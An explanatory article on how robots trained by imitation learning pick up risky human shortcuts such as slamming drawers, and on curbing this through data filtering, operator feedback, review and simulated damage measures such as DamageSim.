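# Filtering unsafe shortcuts out of human demonstrations for robot learning

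## How robots copy people, and what an unsafe shortcut is

Imitation learning is a way of training robots in which a person performs a task and a program learns to reproduce what the person did. Engineers use it because nobody can write rules for every situation a household robot might meet, and a robot that learns by trial and error can break things. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives similar reasons and adds that demonstrating a task is sometimes more efficient than programming it.

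People demonstrating a task sometimes take quick but risky shortcuts, such as slamming a drawer or pouring water next to an open laptop. A robot trained on the recordings can learn the risky behavior along with the skill. Much of the research on this problem changes the data rather than the learning method, by deleting the risky recordings, giving them less weight or describing them more fully.

### What a demonstration records

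Many recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls the robot as it does the task. In a leader-follower system, the operator moves one pair of arms and the robot's arms copy the movement. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, notes that matching joints on the two pairs of arms make this control intuitive and precise. Other projects use a phone or virtual-reality controllers. For the dataset *HABIT* (2026), operators steered two arms with a headset's hand controllers while five cameras recorded the scene ten times a second.

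A demonstration, or episode, is a recording of a person performing the task from start to finish. With the portable system *TRIP-Bag* (2026), the operator squeezes both leader grippers for a second to begin, does the task, and squeezes them again in a marked zone to stop. The system saves synchronized camera images and the position, velocity and effort of each joint 50 times a second. A 20-second task therefore produces 1,000 rows, each pairing what the robot sensed with what the operator made it do. According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a recording may also include rewards, outcomes or notes of human intervention, but many datasets lack some of these fields. If a plate cracks inside a closed drawer, the only sign in the data may be a jolt in the joint readings.

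### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning turns these rows into a policy, the program that chooses the robot's next action from what it senses. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write its loss, the number that training tries to make small, as

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of recorded pairs and $|D|$ is the number of pairs. In each pair, $s$ is the situation (the state) and $a$ is the action the operator took. The adjustable numbers inside the policy are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$, or a probability density when actions vary continuously. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the minus sign makes the loss large when the policy assigns little probability to an action the operator took.

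The formula has no term for what happened next, so a row counts the same whether or not its episode ended with a broken plate.

A simpler variant predicts a single action and minimizes the squared distance between that action and the operator's. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, call this a regression policy. In any situation, a regression policy minimizes that distance by outputting the average of the actions operators took there.

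### Why a wobble fades and a habit stays

Cloning works despite operators' shaky hands because it averages out random errors. Suppose every operator means to push a drawer shut at 0.10 meters per second, and tremor typically adds a random error of 0.03 in either direction. Over 100 independent recordings, the error in the average shrinks by a factor of ten, to 0.003. Averaging doesn't remove errors that come from a shared habit. If operators push too hard whenever the drawer is nearly closed, their errors all go in the same direction, and the average of 10,000 recordings is as wrong as the average of 100.

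Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, compared the two cases in a simulated pick-and-place task, spoiling 40% of the demonstrations in each. With mild defects such as tremor and noise, the trained policy succeeded 55.3% of the time, against 72.0% when it learned from clean data alone. When the gripper opened midway and dropped the object in the spoiled episodes, success was 36.0%, against 62.7% with clean data alone. Bedi's explanation is that wobble averages out during training, while a recurring wrong action does not. The results loosely fit this explanation, but they come from one simple simulator and three training runs per condition. The "mild" defects also lowered success by about 17 points, perhaps partly because they included episodes cut to half their length, which averaging does not fix.

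A small example shows what cloning does with a habit that only some people have. One hundred operators close the same drawer from the same starting position. Sixty push it at 0.1 meters per second and forty slam it at 0.6. Take a policy that samples, meaning that it learns a probability for each action and then draws one at random, and let $p$ be its probability of slamming. Its loss is

$$L(p) = -0.4\log p - 0.6\log(1-p)$$

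which is smallest at $p = 0.4$. The policy slams as often as the operators did. Its loss there is 0.67, while a policy that slams only 1% of the time has a loss of 1.85, and for one that never slams the loss is infinite. Judged by the training objective, the careful robot is the bad copy. If each closing is a fresh draw, the chance that the sampling policy slams at least one drawer in ten is above 99%.

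A regression policy instead outputs the average speed, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30 meters per second, which nobody used. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general case, in which the average of several valid strategies is usually not one of them. Whether the average speed is safe for a drawer depends on the contents. Averaging raises the risk of tipping the glasses inside from 40% to 100% if they tip over at any speed above 0.25 meters per second, but removes the risk if they stay upright at speeds up to 0.40.

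A policy could also always take the most common action, which here is the gentle push.

| How the policy chooses | Closing speed (m/s) | Too fast, if glasses tip above 0.25 | Too fast, if glasses tip above 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the demonstrated actions | 0.1 or 0.6 | 40% of closings | 40% of closings |
| Averages them | 0.30 | every closing | none |
| Takes the most common one | 0.1 | none | none |

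Always taking the most common action can correct some errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it was right more than 80% of the time; when it sampled, it stayed near the level of a single expert. Choosing the most likely answer worked because the experts' mistakes were independent. But slamming the drawer is a mistake that people share, because everyone in a hurry discovers the same trick. If sixty of the hundred operators had slammed it, a policy that takes the most common action would slam it every time.

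*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the squared error that an averaging policy can never remove into variation within each strategy and variation between strategies. For the drawer, with the tremor from earlier, the variation within strategies is 0.0009 and the variation between them is 0.06, almost seventy times as large. A developer who saw so much remaining error could suspect two habits in the data, but couldn't tell from the number which of them breaks the glasses.

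Real datasets are rarely this tidy. When Pan and colleagues took trained sampling policies and replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, the success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a delicate tool-hanging task. Datres and colleagues likewise found few situations with clearly separate strategies in the standard simulated benchmarks, although their own robot task, built to have two strategies, did behave as the theory predicts. The difference between sampling and averaging may therefore matter less in practice than the drawer example suggests. These results give only limited reassurance about safety, because the tests counted successes, and slamming the drawer would count as one. Habits also tend to occur together with visible details. If the people who slam the drawer also grip the handle from above, the camera images distinguish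 them from the people who don't slam it, and any kind of policy will slam the drawer whenever its hand is above the handle.

### Distribution shift

Cloning has another weakness, which limits how much data can be thrown away. The policy trains on situations that the operators reached, but once it runs, its own actions determine which situations it encounters next. These can drift away from the training data, a problem called distribution shift. As Belkhale and colleagues explain, the policy's action differs slightly from the operator's, so the next situation differs slightly from the recorded one. The policy is less reliable there and errs a little more. After enough steps, the gripper is somewhere no demonstration covered.

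*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. Robots' actions vary continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in this setting the error of a smooth policy that outputs one fixed action per situation can grow exponentially with the task's length, even when the physical system is stable and the demonstrator is consistent. The paper's simulations suggest that the problem is less severe for policies that sample their actions and for policies that commit to several actions at a time. The paper also proves that simple cloning avoids the problem when the demonstrations are spread widely enough. Another remedy, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning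 and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is to let the learner act, ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and retrain it on the answers, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

Because of drift, a robot can knock over a glass even if no demonstrator ever did. Deleting episodes can also leave it unprepared for situations it drifts into. The recording in which someone forces a drawer may be the only one that shows how a stuck drawer behaves, so a policy trained without it may have no relevant data to draw on when a drawer sticks.

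### Defining an unsafe shortcut

Research on safe learning usually keeps two accounts for each episode, one for progress on the task and one for harm. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, use the standard framework, a constrained Markov decision process. At each moment $t$ the robot earns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ for progress and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, which is zero or more, for harm or rule-breaking. An episode $\tau$ of $T$ moments then has a task return and a safety cost:

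$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t), \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between zero and one, makes later moments count for less; close to one, it hardly matters. Burnwal and colleagues call an episode "non-preferred" if it earns a high return but violates a constraint. An unsafe shortcut fits the same description. With $R_{\min}$ for the return at which the task counts as done and $b$ for the limit on safety cost, it is an episode with

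$$R(\tau)\ge R_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad C(\tau)>b$$

The everyday word adds that the breach saves time or effort, which is why people repeat it.

Whoever builds the system decides what the cost measures. In *OopsieVerse*, a simulator of household damage, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) give every object a health of 100 and treat an episode as safe if every object stays above 95, so the limit is about five points of damage. They designed most of their tasks to have both a tempting but damaging way to reach the goal, such as forcing a door, and a gentler way that takes more care. Suppose that slamming the drawer does eight points of damage and closing it gently does none. The forty slams are then unsafe shortcuts.

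A limit on average cost can hide unsafe shortcuts. In the standard framework, a policy is safe if its expected cost stays within the limit. The sampling policy from the example passes because its expected cost is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, below the limit of five, even though it breaks that limit in two closings out of five. Judging each rollout (a test run of the trained policy) separately avoids this problem. The completion rate is the share of rollouts that reach the goal, and the safe completion rate is the share that reach it within the safety limit. The difference is the share of rollouts that are unsafe shortcuts. The sampling policy completes 100% of its closings but only 60% safely. Balaji and colleagues measured a wider gap on a countertop-wiping task, where a policy trained on all the demonstrations completed every run but only 35% safely.

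### Failures, clumsiness and misleading cues

An unsafe shortcut is easy to mistake for other kinds of bad data, but the usual fixes for those do not catch unsafe shortcuts.

If a demonstrator fails to close a drawer, the demonstration has a low return, so checking outcomes finds it. An unsafe shortcut passes the same check because the drawer does close. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) released 3,718 real-robot episodes. It sorts the 3,118 policy rollouts into 724 successful, 106 suboptimal and 2,288 failed. The other 600 episodes are human demonstrations, which are all labeled "successful" and end with the full reward, so the label wouldn't help someone find a risky one.

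Clumsy demonstrations finish the task within the limit but do it badly, with a pause halfway or a wandering path. Belkhale and colleagues note that pauses and noisy actions make cloning harder, which is a good reason to remove some of this data, but the reason is performance rather than safety. Filtering for performance can even favor unsafe demonstrations. Belkhale and colleagues also treat speed as a common mark of a good demonstration, since a shorter episode leaves less room for errors to build up, and slamming a drawer makes the episode very short.

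"Shortcut learning" is a different problem, in which a model relies on a cue that is irrelevant to the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on one instruction filmed from one camera position and a different instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction because it had tied the action to the viewpoint and ignored the words. The operators in such a dataset may have been careful. More varied data is the remedy for shortcut learning, but it would not correct unsafe demonstrations. If operators slammed drawers in many different kitchens, the robot would learn to do the same.

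### Choosing data, choosing behavior

Filtering removes episodes or moments from the training data, or gives them less weight. Relabeling keeps them but attaches a description of how safely the person did the task, so that a user can later ask the policy for the safe version. Preference filtering filters by a score learned from human judgments of which behavior is worse.

If a policy copies the frequencies in its demonstrations, the effect of filtering is easy to calculate. Suppose 40 of 100 demonstrations slam the drawer. If 30 of those are deleted, the policy slams 10 times in 70, or 14% of the time. If all 40 are kept at a tenth of their weight, the rate is 4 in 64, or about 6%. The loss function is the same in both cases, so the person who sets the weights decides how often the robot will slam drawers.

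That decision depends on judgments that can't be made from the recordings alone. Slamming a drawer may be fine if it holds socks but not if it holds glasses. A stricter limit may mean a slower robot or fewer examples to learn from, and the robot's owner and the owner of the glasses might weigh that tradeoff differently. Control over the data also gives control over the robot. *JEDI* (2026) presents a policy that takes demonstrations while in use, without retraining, and warns that the policy will follow wrong or harmful ones too. The paper recommends restricting who can add demonstrations and keeping separate safety limits on the robot.

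## How risky habits get into the recordings, and how to prevent them

### Who records the demonstrations

In 2026, many demonstrations come from hourly workers who spend whole shifts repeating one household task through a robot. Fernando Flores, an operator at the San Francisco startup Encord, can spend eight hours making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. He said the repetition can cause discomfort.

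A job advertisement from the robotics company Physical Intelligence offers $25 an hour for eight-hour shifts, at least five days a week, with one shift running from midnight to 8 a.m. Operators stand at a workstation and get half an hour for lunch and two paid breaks. The company expects them to meet goals for the volume and quality of their data each shift.

Five current and former workers on Tesla's humanoid robot described similar goals in Business Insider's *Inside the glass-walled Tesla lab where workers train the Optimus robot*. Tesla expects at least four hours of usable video per shift, and an online dashboard shows each worker's grades for quality and quantity. Workers follow a thick manual, work with a peer who checks their movements, and can face penalties for unsatisfactory footage. In June 2025, Tesla began moving from teleoperation to filming the workers' own movements, so most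 of them no longer operate robots.

China does this work on a larger scale, with state money. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) reports more than 40 state-funded training centers, about two dozen of them fully operational. One Shanghai startup employs hundreds of young people who wear headsets and exoskeletons and repeat tasks such as opening and closing a microwave door. The startup AgiBot runs a Shanghai warehouse 17 hours a day, according to Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025). At the country's largest center, in Beijing, each robot has its own trainer. The manager told The Standard, for *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*, that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data.

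Data collectors earn modest pay. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), which covers headset operators among other collectors, lists 120 yuan a day (about $18) in its headline. Some recruits leave within a month. Collectors who wear sensors and work without a robot can earn about 200 yuan a day, according to The Standard. Rest of World interviewed a woman in Shandong who films her own housework for 20 yuan an hour.

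### Whether targets reward speed

These reports are good evidence that employers set volume targets, but none describes an operator slamming a drawer or forcing a door to meet one. The idea that targets encourage risky speed is therefore a plausible inference.

Trainers who record hundreds of episodes a day could have a strong incentive to rush. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that 40 trainers at one center produce more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day, or about 500 each. If a piece is one episode and a shift lasts eight hours, a trainer has about 58 seconds per episode, including the time to reset the scene. Closing a 40-centimeter drawer takes 4 seconds at 0.1 meters per second and 0.7 seconds at 0.6 meters per second, so a trainer who slammed the drawer once in each of 500 episodes would save about 28 minutes.

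But the incentive to rush depends on what the employer counts. Tesla counts hours of video, so a worker who finishes a task sooner has recorded less toward the target. Rushing doesn't help there and may hurt, since each extra repetition needs another reset. A target that counts episodes does reward rushing, unless reviewers reject the rushed episodes. Physical Intelligence's advertisement doesn't specify which unit it counts.

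### Causes other than haste

A careful operator can still record a risky episode. The most direct cause is that many teleoperation systems send no force back to the operator's hand, so the operator can't feel a drawer jam. Cuan, Okamura and Khansari (2022), in *Leveraging Haptic Feedback to Improve Data Quality and Quantity*, point out that the robot's sensors may record contact forces that the operator never feels. The operator then has to judge force by eye, but a stiff handle looks much the same under a light push and a heavy one.

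Judging by eye is harder through a camera. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research and lists poor depth perception and misaligned camera views among the causes of bad grasps, stalls and repeated corrections. Cuan and her coauthors had operators stand in the same room as the robot because its camera gave no depth information. Operators in another city can't do this. The Massachusetts company Tutor Intelligence, for example, has operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston, the Miami Herald reported.

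Distance also adds delay. If the picture arrives 0.3 seconds late, a gripper moving at 0.1 meters per second travels another 3 centimeters after touching something before the operator sees the contact. At 0.6 meters per second it travels 18 centimeters, or pushes hard against whatever has stopped it. Research on remote-controlled robots in space, which Narayanan and colleagues cite, found that late or incomplete images made manipulation worse. A careful operator can compensate by moving slowly, but that makes it harder to meet an episode target.

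The evidence on fatigue is mostly testimony. Tesla workers told Business Insider about back and neck injuries, and about severe motion sickness from long sessions in a headset with a poor image. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, name fatigue and distraction among the reasons people spoil demonstrations, but do not measure either. A simple test would be to compare contact forces in the first and last hours of a shift.

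Inexperience is a better-supported cause. Narayanan and colleagues review research that found novices move more slowly than experts, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations. These findings describe clumsiness more than shortcuts. Practice may make shortcuts more common, because people have to know a task well to find a quicker way to do it. A novice might bang a drawer by accident, but a practiced operator could bang it the same way 500 times, and averaging the demonstrations doesn't remove such a consistent error.

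Carelessness in a simulator may have no consequences. When Flores spills real coffee, he loses the attempt, but an operator who drops a can in simulation just presses reset, and in many simulators a glass can't break. People are probably rougher under these conditions, but showing this would require the same people to do the same task in simulation and on a real robot. The household simulator OopsieVerse can show operators the damage as it happens.

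### What operators' errors do to the robot

Research on imperfect demonstrations long relied on artificial errors, such as random actions inserted into a good recording. The 2021 robomimic study, by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, was an early attempt to use real errors. As Sojib and Begum describe it, the study's "multi-human" dataset contains demonstrations from several people, some of whom took long, inefficient paths but eventually finished the task. Standard behavior cloning did worse on this mixed data. A policy with a memory of recent steps became more robust, mainly because the detours covered more situations. Differences between operators can therefore help or hurt task success, depending on the learning method, but these results don't cover safety.

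To get a wider range of errors, Sojib and Begum recruited 15 people aged 18 to 30 with no robotics experience, who steered a robot arm by tilting and rotating a phone. Three tasks were in simulation (lifting a block, moving a can and a task called Square), and two used a real arm (closing a drawer and putting a spoon in a cup). The resulting dataset, Layman V1.0, has 1,200 demonstrations, including some by an expert.

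Sojib and Begum sorted the bad demonstrations into three groups. In some, the person struggled but finished, for instance by knocking the spoon holder out of place but still getting the spoon into the cup. In others, the person failed. The rest contained deliberate errors, such as picking up the spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on expert demonstrations alone, then trained again with a fifth of them replaced by demonstrations from one group. The table shows the share of test runs in which each policy completed the task.

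| Task | Expert data only | 20% struggled but finished | 20% failed | 20% deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Move a can (simulated) | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Square (simulated) | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
| Close a drawer (real) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Spoon into cup (real) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Demonstrations that reached the goal, and so would have passed a check on outcomes, did nearly as much harm as failed ones.

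The errors themselves probably had a smaller effect than the numbers suggest. Apart from Square, the good demonstrations all came from one expert, so adding lay users' demonstrations introduced different styles as well as mistakes. The experiment had no condition with good demonstrations from lay users, which would have separated the two effects. The real-robot percentages are also suspiciously round, which suggests few test runs.

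The paper's title refers to a path toward "safe" imitation learning, but Sojib and Begum measured only task success in their experiments. They mention a novice slamming a refrigerator door as an example, but they didn't count slams in the demonstrations or in the policies' test runs.

Their remedy is a filter that looks for demonstrations inconsistent with the rest. It trains a cloning policy together with a weight for each demonstration, and pushes the weight toward zero when the policy can't reproduce that demonstration well. Removing the failed demonstrations it found raised success from 23% to 52% on Square and from 0% to 100% on the drawer. It had more trouble with skilled misbehavior. On the can task, it missed 4 of 30 genuine failures but 13 of 30 deliberate errors, because the expert who made them moved as efficiently as in a good demonstration. A well-practiced shortcut would probably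 be hard to find for the same reason. The filter also assumes that most demonstrations are correct, so if most operators slam the drawer, it would likely filter out the gentle closings instead.

### Written instructions

Preventing a risky demonstration avoids having to find it later, and the easiest first step is to tell operators what to avoid. Cuan and colleagues give an unusually detailed example from a study in which operators used a mobile robot to open office doors with latch handles. The instructions asked operators to open the door "as gently and efficiently as possible" and to press the latch straight down with one robot finger. Operators also had to mark an episode as a failure if the robot's fingers snapped off, the robot went into an error state, or it stayed in contact with the door after opening it.

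"Gently" and "efficiently" can conflict, and the rules for marking failures didn't establish which took priority. They didn't list excessive force as a failure, so an operator who shoved the handle hard, opened the door and let go in time had recorded a success. The instructions also set a daily goal of about 200 successful openings or eight hours of work, whichever came first, so operators who worked faster could finish their day early.

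Three of the nine operators repeatedly departed from the instructions, and the researchers excluded all their data from training. All nine were professionals with between two and 18 months of experience, and each had practiced the task for an hour. If a third of paid professionals don't comply in a supervised study, a written rule isn't enough on its own.

### Touch feedback

The main purpose of the door study was to test whether a sense of touch improves demonstrations. A sensor in the robot's wrist measured the contact force, and the hand controller vibrated more strongly as the force increased. With $F$ for the force in newtons, the strength of the vibration, in units of gravitational acceleration, was

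$$A(F)=\begin{cases}0 & F<2\\[2pt] \dfrac{9F}{255}\times 1.76 & 2\le F<24\\[6pt] 1.76 & F\ge 24\end{cases}$$

A 10-newton push, roughly the weight of a liter of water, produced a vibration of 0.62. Just below 24 newtons the vibration was about 1.5. At 24 it jumped to the maximum and stayed there, so a push of 30 newtons felt the same as one of 100. According to the instructions, much stronger buzzing meant that operators were exceeding the robot's safe force limits and should back away and try again. The limit was also meant to protect the robot, and a wine glass would need a much lower one.

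Each operator worked one day with vibration and one day without, in random order. Their success rate was 9.5% higher with vibration. The study's main figure is a 6% gain in throughput, which appears to be the difference in the share of recordings the researchers kept after clean-up, 36% with vibration and 30% without.

The researchers then trained six policies, three on each kind of data, and cut the vibration datasets down to the size of the others so that any difference would come from data quality. The policies received only camera images, without force readings. On right-swinging doors, success was 79% with the vibration data and 78% without. On left-swinging doors, which the right-handed operators found harder, the vibration data gave a 24% advantage, and for policies trained on both kinds of door the advantage was 10%. The average improvement was 11%, which came from operators behaving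 differently when they could feel the door.

It is unknown whether the robot also became gentler, because the study measured task success, speed and the operators' sense of workload but did not compare how hard the policies pushed. Some rough behavior did count against a policy, since runs in which a finger snapped off or the robot kept pressing on the door were not counted as successes. A natural follow-up would be to publish the highest contact force in every demonstration and test run, which the wrist sensor already measures.

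Vibration can only inform the operator. It should help someone who doesn't realize that the drawer has jammed, but an operator who knows and is behind on the day's target can ignore it.

### Feedback after each episode

Another approach is to tell operators what went wrong before they repeat it. Narayanan and colleagues at Siemens built DQAF (Data Quality Assessment and Feedback), a system that reviews each episode as soon as it ends.

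The system first estimates progress through the task. At 2.5-second intervals in the recording, a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, processes a short clip alongside captioned pictures of an expert doing the same task. It estimates the current subtask and how much of it is complete, and flags anomalies such as a return to an earlier subtask.

A separate program calculates four measures from the robot's own data: how often the commands approach the limits of their range, how jerky the motion is, how often the gripper flips between open and closed, and how much of the time the robot hardly moves. The system converts each measure $m_k$ into a subscore $\phi_k$ between zero and one and takes a weighted average, with weights $w_k$, on a ten-point scale:

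$$q(\tau)=10\cdot\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(m_k(\tau))}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An equally weighted average can hide one bad subscore. An episode with three perfect subscores and a fourth of 0.2 still gets 8 out of 10, so the feedback to the operator matters more than the total. The system matches each problem to the subtask during which it occurred, and a language model writes a note on what failed, where, and what to change. After failed handovers between the robot's two hands, for example, the feedback was to grasp the object at its very edge to leave room for the receiving hand. In another case the handover succeeded, but the data showed both arms stretched close to their joint limits, which was hard to see in the video.

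None of the four measures uses contact force, and the one for jerkiness ignores speed by design. It is

$$\log\left(\frac{T^3}{v_{\max}^2}\int_0^T \lVert j(t)\rVert^2\,dt\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode, $v_{\max}$ the highest speed and $j(t)$ the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If an operator makes the same movement six times faster, the integral grows by a factor of $6^5$ while the fraction in front of it shrinks by the same factor, so the result doesn't change. A drawer slammed at 0.6 meters per second is exactly as "smooth" as one closed at 0.1, unless the impact jolts the robot's joints. DQAF could give useful warnings about force if someone added a force measure and a limit, but the published version is a coach for skill.

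Narayanan and colleagues tested DQAF on 100 episodes in which a humanoid robot put an object in a box. An expert judged 28 of them to be failures. DQAF caught 24 of the 28 and wrongly flagged two successes. It tended to miss failures when something partly blocked the camera's view.

They then tried the feedback on three novices, who recorded 30 episodes per task. On the handover task, only Operator 3 received feedback.

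| Handover task | Feedback | Seconds per episode | Quality score | Major errors per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | No | 45.4 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Operator 2 | No | 71.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 53% |
| Operator 3 | Yes | 51.0 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 87% |

Operator 3 made the fewest errors and improved steadily, while Operator 1 was faster but less accurate. Only one person received feedback, so the difference could easily reflect talent, and the researchers call the study exploratory. The outcome measures also favor the system, because the feedback teaches people to raise the same quality score used to evaluate them, and episodes with up to three errors counted as successes. The study suggests only that prompt, specific feedback may help beginners improve faster. It did not train a policy on the data or measure force or damage, so it does not show whether the resulting robots are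 safer.

### Supervisor review

In the Siemens study, a human expert reviewed an episode in about 15 seconds, while DQAF took 43 seconds after the episode ended, or about 20 if it started during the recording. The expert was also better at judging subtle progress on video, but the system was more thorough with the robot's data.

The Wuhan center produces 20,000 episodes a day, if each piece of data is an episode. Reviewing them all at 15 seconds each would take 83 hours, which means about ten full-time reviewers for 40 trainers. A center that can't afford this could review a random sample, which may be enough to change operators' behavior. If resetting the drawer takes 30 seconds, an episode takes 34 seconds with a gentle closing and 30.7 with a slam, so slamming yields 11% more episodes per hour. That advantage disappears if rejected episodes don't count toward the target and reviewers reject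 more than about one slam in ten.

This only works if reviewers reject slams, but the standards employers describe mostly concern visible mistakes. At Encord, Flores deletes his own attempts when coffee spills, and he told the Miami Herald that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds make the data bad. A pot that he banged down without spilling might well stay in the data. In the door study, the researchers removed episodes in which the gripper collided with the door and those longer than 20 seconds, a limit that excludes slow episodes even if they are gentle. In Wuhan, staff review and clean the data before training, but Xinhua does not report what makes them reject an episode.

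## Deciding what counts as unsafe

A reviewer needs a criterion for rejecting an episode. A robotics team can measure physical damage, use the force and speed limits in safety standards, follow the law, write down principles, or rely on the judgment of whoever watches the recording. These criteria give different results even in simple cases.

Suppose one operator slams a drawer of glasses and none break. A second slowly forces a jammed drawer until its runner bends. A third carries a full jug over an open laptop without spilling. A driver whose car records training data rolls through a stop sign at an empty intersection.

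| Criterion | Slammed drawer, glasses survive | Jammed drawer, bent runner | Jug over a laptop, no spill | Rolling past a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured damage | Usually passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Force and speed limits | Fails if the limit is below 0.6 m/s | Fails if the force is over the limit | Passes | Not covered |
| Law | Passes in one's own home | Passes in one's own home | Passes in one's own home | Fails |
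| Written principles | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Fails if a rule keeps liquids away from electronics | Fails if a rule requires obeying the law |
| Reviewer's judgment | Probably fails | May pass, since force is hard to see | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

A computer can measure damage in thousands of episodes without anyone watching them, but damage depends partly on luck. Suppose operators carry the jug over the laptop in 40 of 100 episodes, and water spills on the laptop in two of those 40. Deleting the two episodes with spills leaves 38 risky episodes out of 98, so a policy that copies the frequencies in its data still carries the jug over the laptop about 39% of the time. A rule against holding liquids over electronics would remove all 40.

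### How DamageSim calculates damage

OopsieVerse, the household damage simulator, has a component called DamageSim. At every simulation step, DamageSim splits each contact force on a rigid part of an object into two components, one parallel to that part's acceleration and one perpendicular to it. The parallel component represents impact, since a blow changes how an object moves. The perpendicular component represents sustained pressure, such as squeezing or pushing against something that can't move. Adding up the sizes of each component over all points of contact gives an impact force $F_\parallel$ and a sustained force $F_\perp$.

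When a gripper lifts an egg, its two fingers press on opposite sides of the shell, perhaps with 10 newtons each. These forces cancel out, so they don't affect the egg's motion, but together they might crack the shell. DamageSim adds their sizes to get 20 newtons of sustained force.

Balaji and colleagues combine the two forces into a mechanical load $\varepsilon$ and calculate the damage $d_{\text{mech}}$ from it:

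$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon - E,\ 0)$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. A paper cup usually survives a drop better than a squeeze, so its $\beta$ should be higher than its $\alpha$. The threshold $E$ is the load the part can bear without harm, and $\Lambda$ is how fast damage builds up beyond it. Fragile objects get a low threshold and a high rate. The threshold is needed because ordinary contact also involves force. A table pushes up on a two-kilogram pot with about 20 newtons, which shouldn't count as damage.

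Each part starts with a health of 100 and loses the calculated damage at every step. An object's health is the health of its worst part, so a cabinet with one ruined hinge counts as ruined. The robot also has a health score.

Heat, cold and liquid follow the same pattern:

$$d_{\text{therm}} = \Lambda_{\text{hot}}\max(T-T_{\text{hot}},0)+\Lambda_{\text{cold}}\max(T_{\text{cold}}-T,0)$$

$$d_{\text{fluid}}=\Lambda_{\text{fluid}}\max(c-C,0)$$

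Here $T$ is the object's temperature, and $T_{\text{hot}}$ and $T_{\text{cold}}$ are the limits of the range it tolerates. The variable $c$ is the number of simulated liquid particles touching a part, and $C$ is the number the part can take before damage begins. A laptop would have a low $C$ and a high $\Lambda_{\text{fluid}}$, while a waterproof object could have a $C$ so high that liquid never damages it.

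DamageSim works in two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, but only OmniGibson provides the temperatures and liquids that these formulas need, so a soaked laptop in RoboCasa would keep its full health.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An operator forces a jammed drawer, which produces an impact force of 20 and a sustained force of 30 for two time steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the load at each step is

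$$\varepsilon = 0.5\times 20 + 1\times 30 = 40$$

In this example, a drawer starts with a health of 100 and bears a load of 40 for two steps. Each unit of load above the threshold does 0.4 points of damage per step. If the threshold is 30, the drawer loses 4 points per step and ends at 92. Balaji and colleagues' episode filter removes any demonstration in which an object's health falls below 95, so it removes this one. If the threshold is 35, the drawer loses 2 points per step and ends at 96, so the filter keeps the demonstration and the robot learns from it.

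The operator did exactly the same thing in both cases. The outcome changes at a threshold of 33.75, and someone chose the number. The other settings can also reverse the decision:

| Setting | Load | Final health | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 30 | 40 | 92 | Cut |
| Threshold 35 | 40 | 96 | Kept |
| Threshold 30, damage rate halved to 0.2 | 40 | 96 | Kept |
| Threshold 30, sustained-force weight lowered to 0.8 | 34 | 96.8 | Kept |
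| Threshold 35, contact lasts one step longer | 40 | 94 | Cut |
| Threshold 30, health limit lowered to 90 | 40 | 92 | Kept |

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that users have to enter the values for each object or part by hand, although material properties suggest many of them. They believe language models could do much of this work. That would save time, but a model's guess of 35 instead of 30 would still affect which demonstrations the robot copies, and fewer people might notice it.

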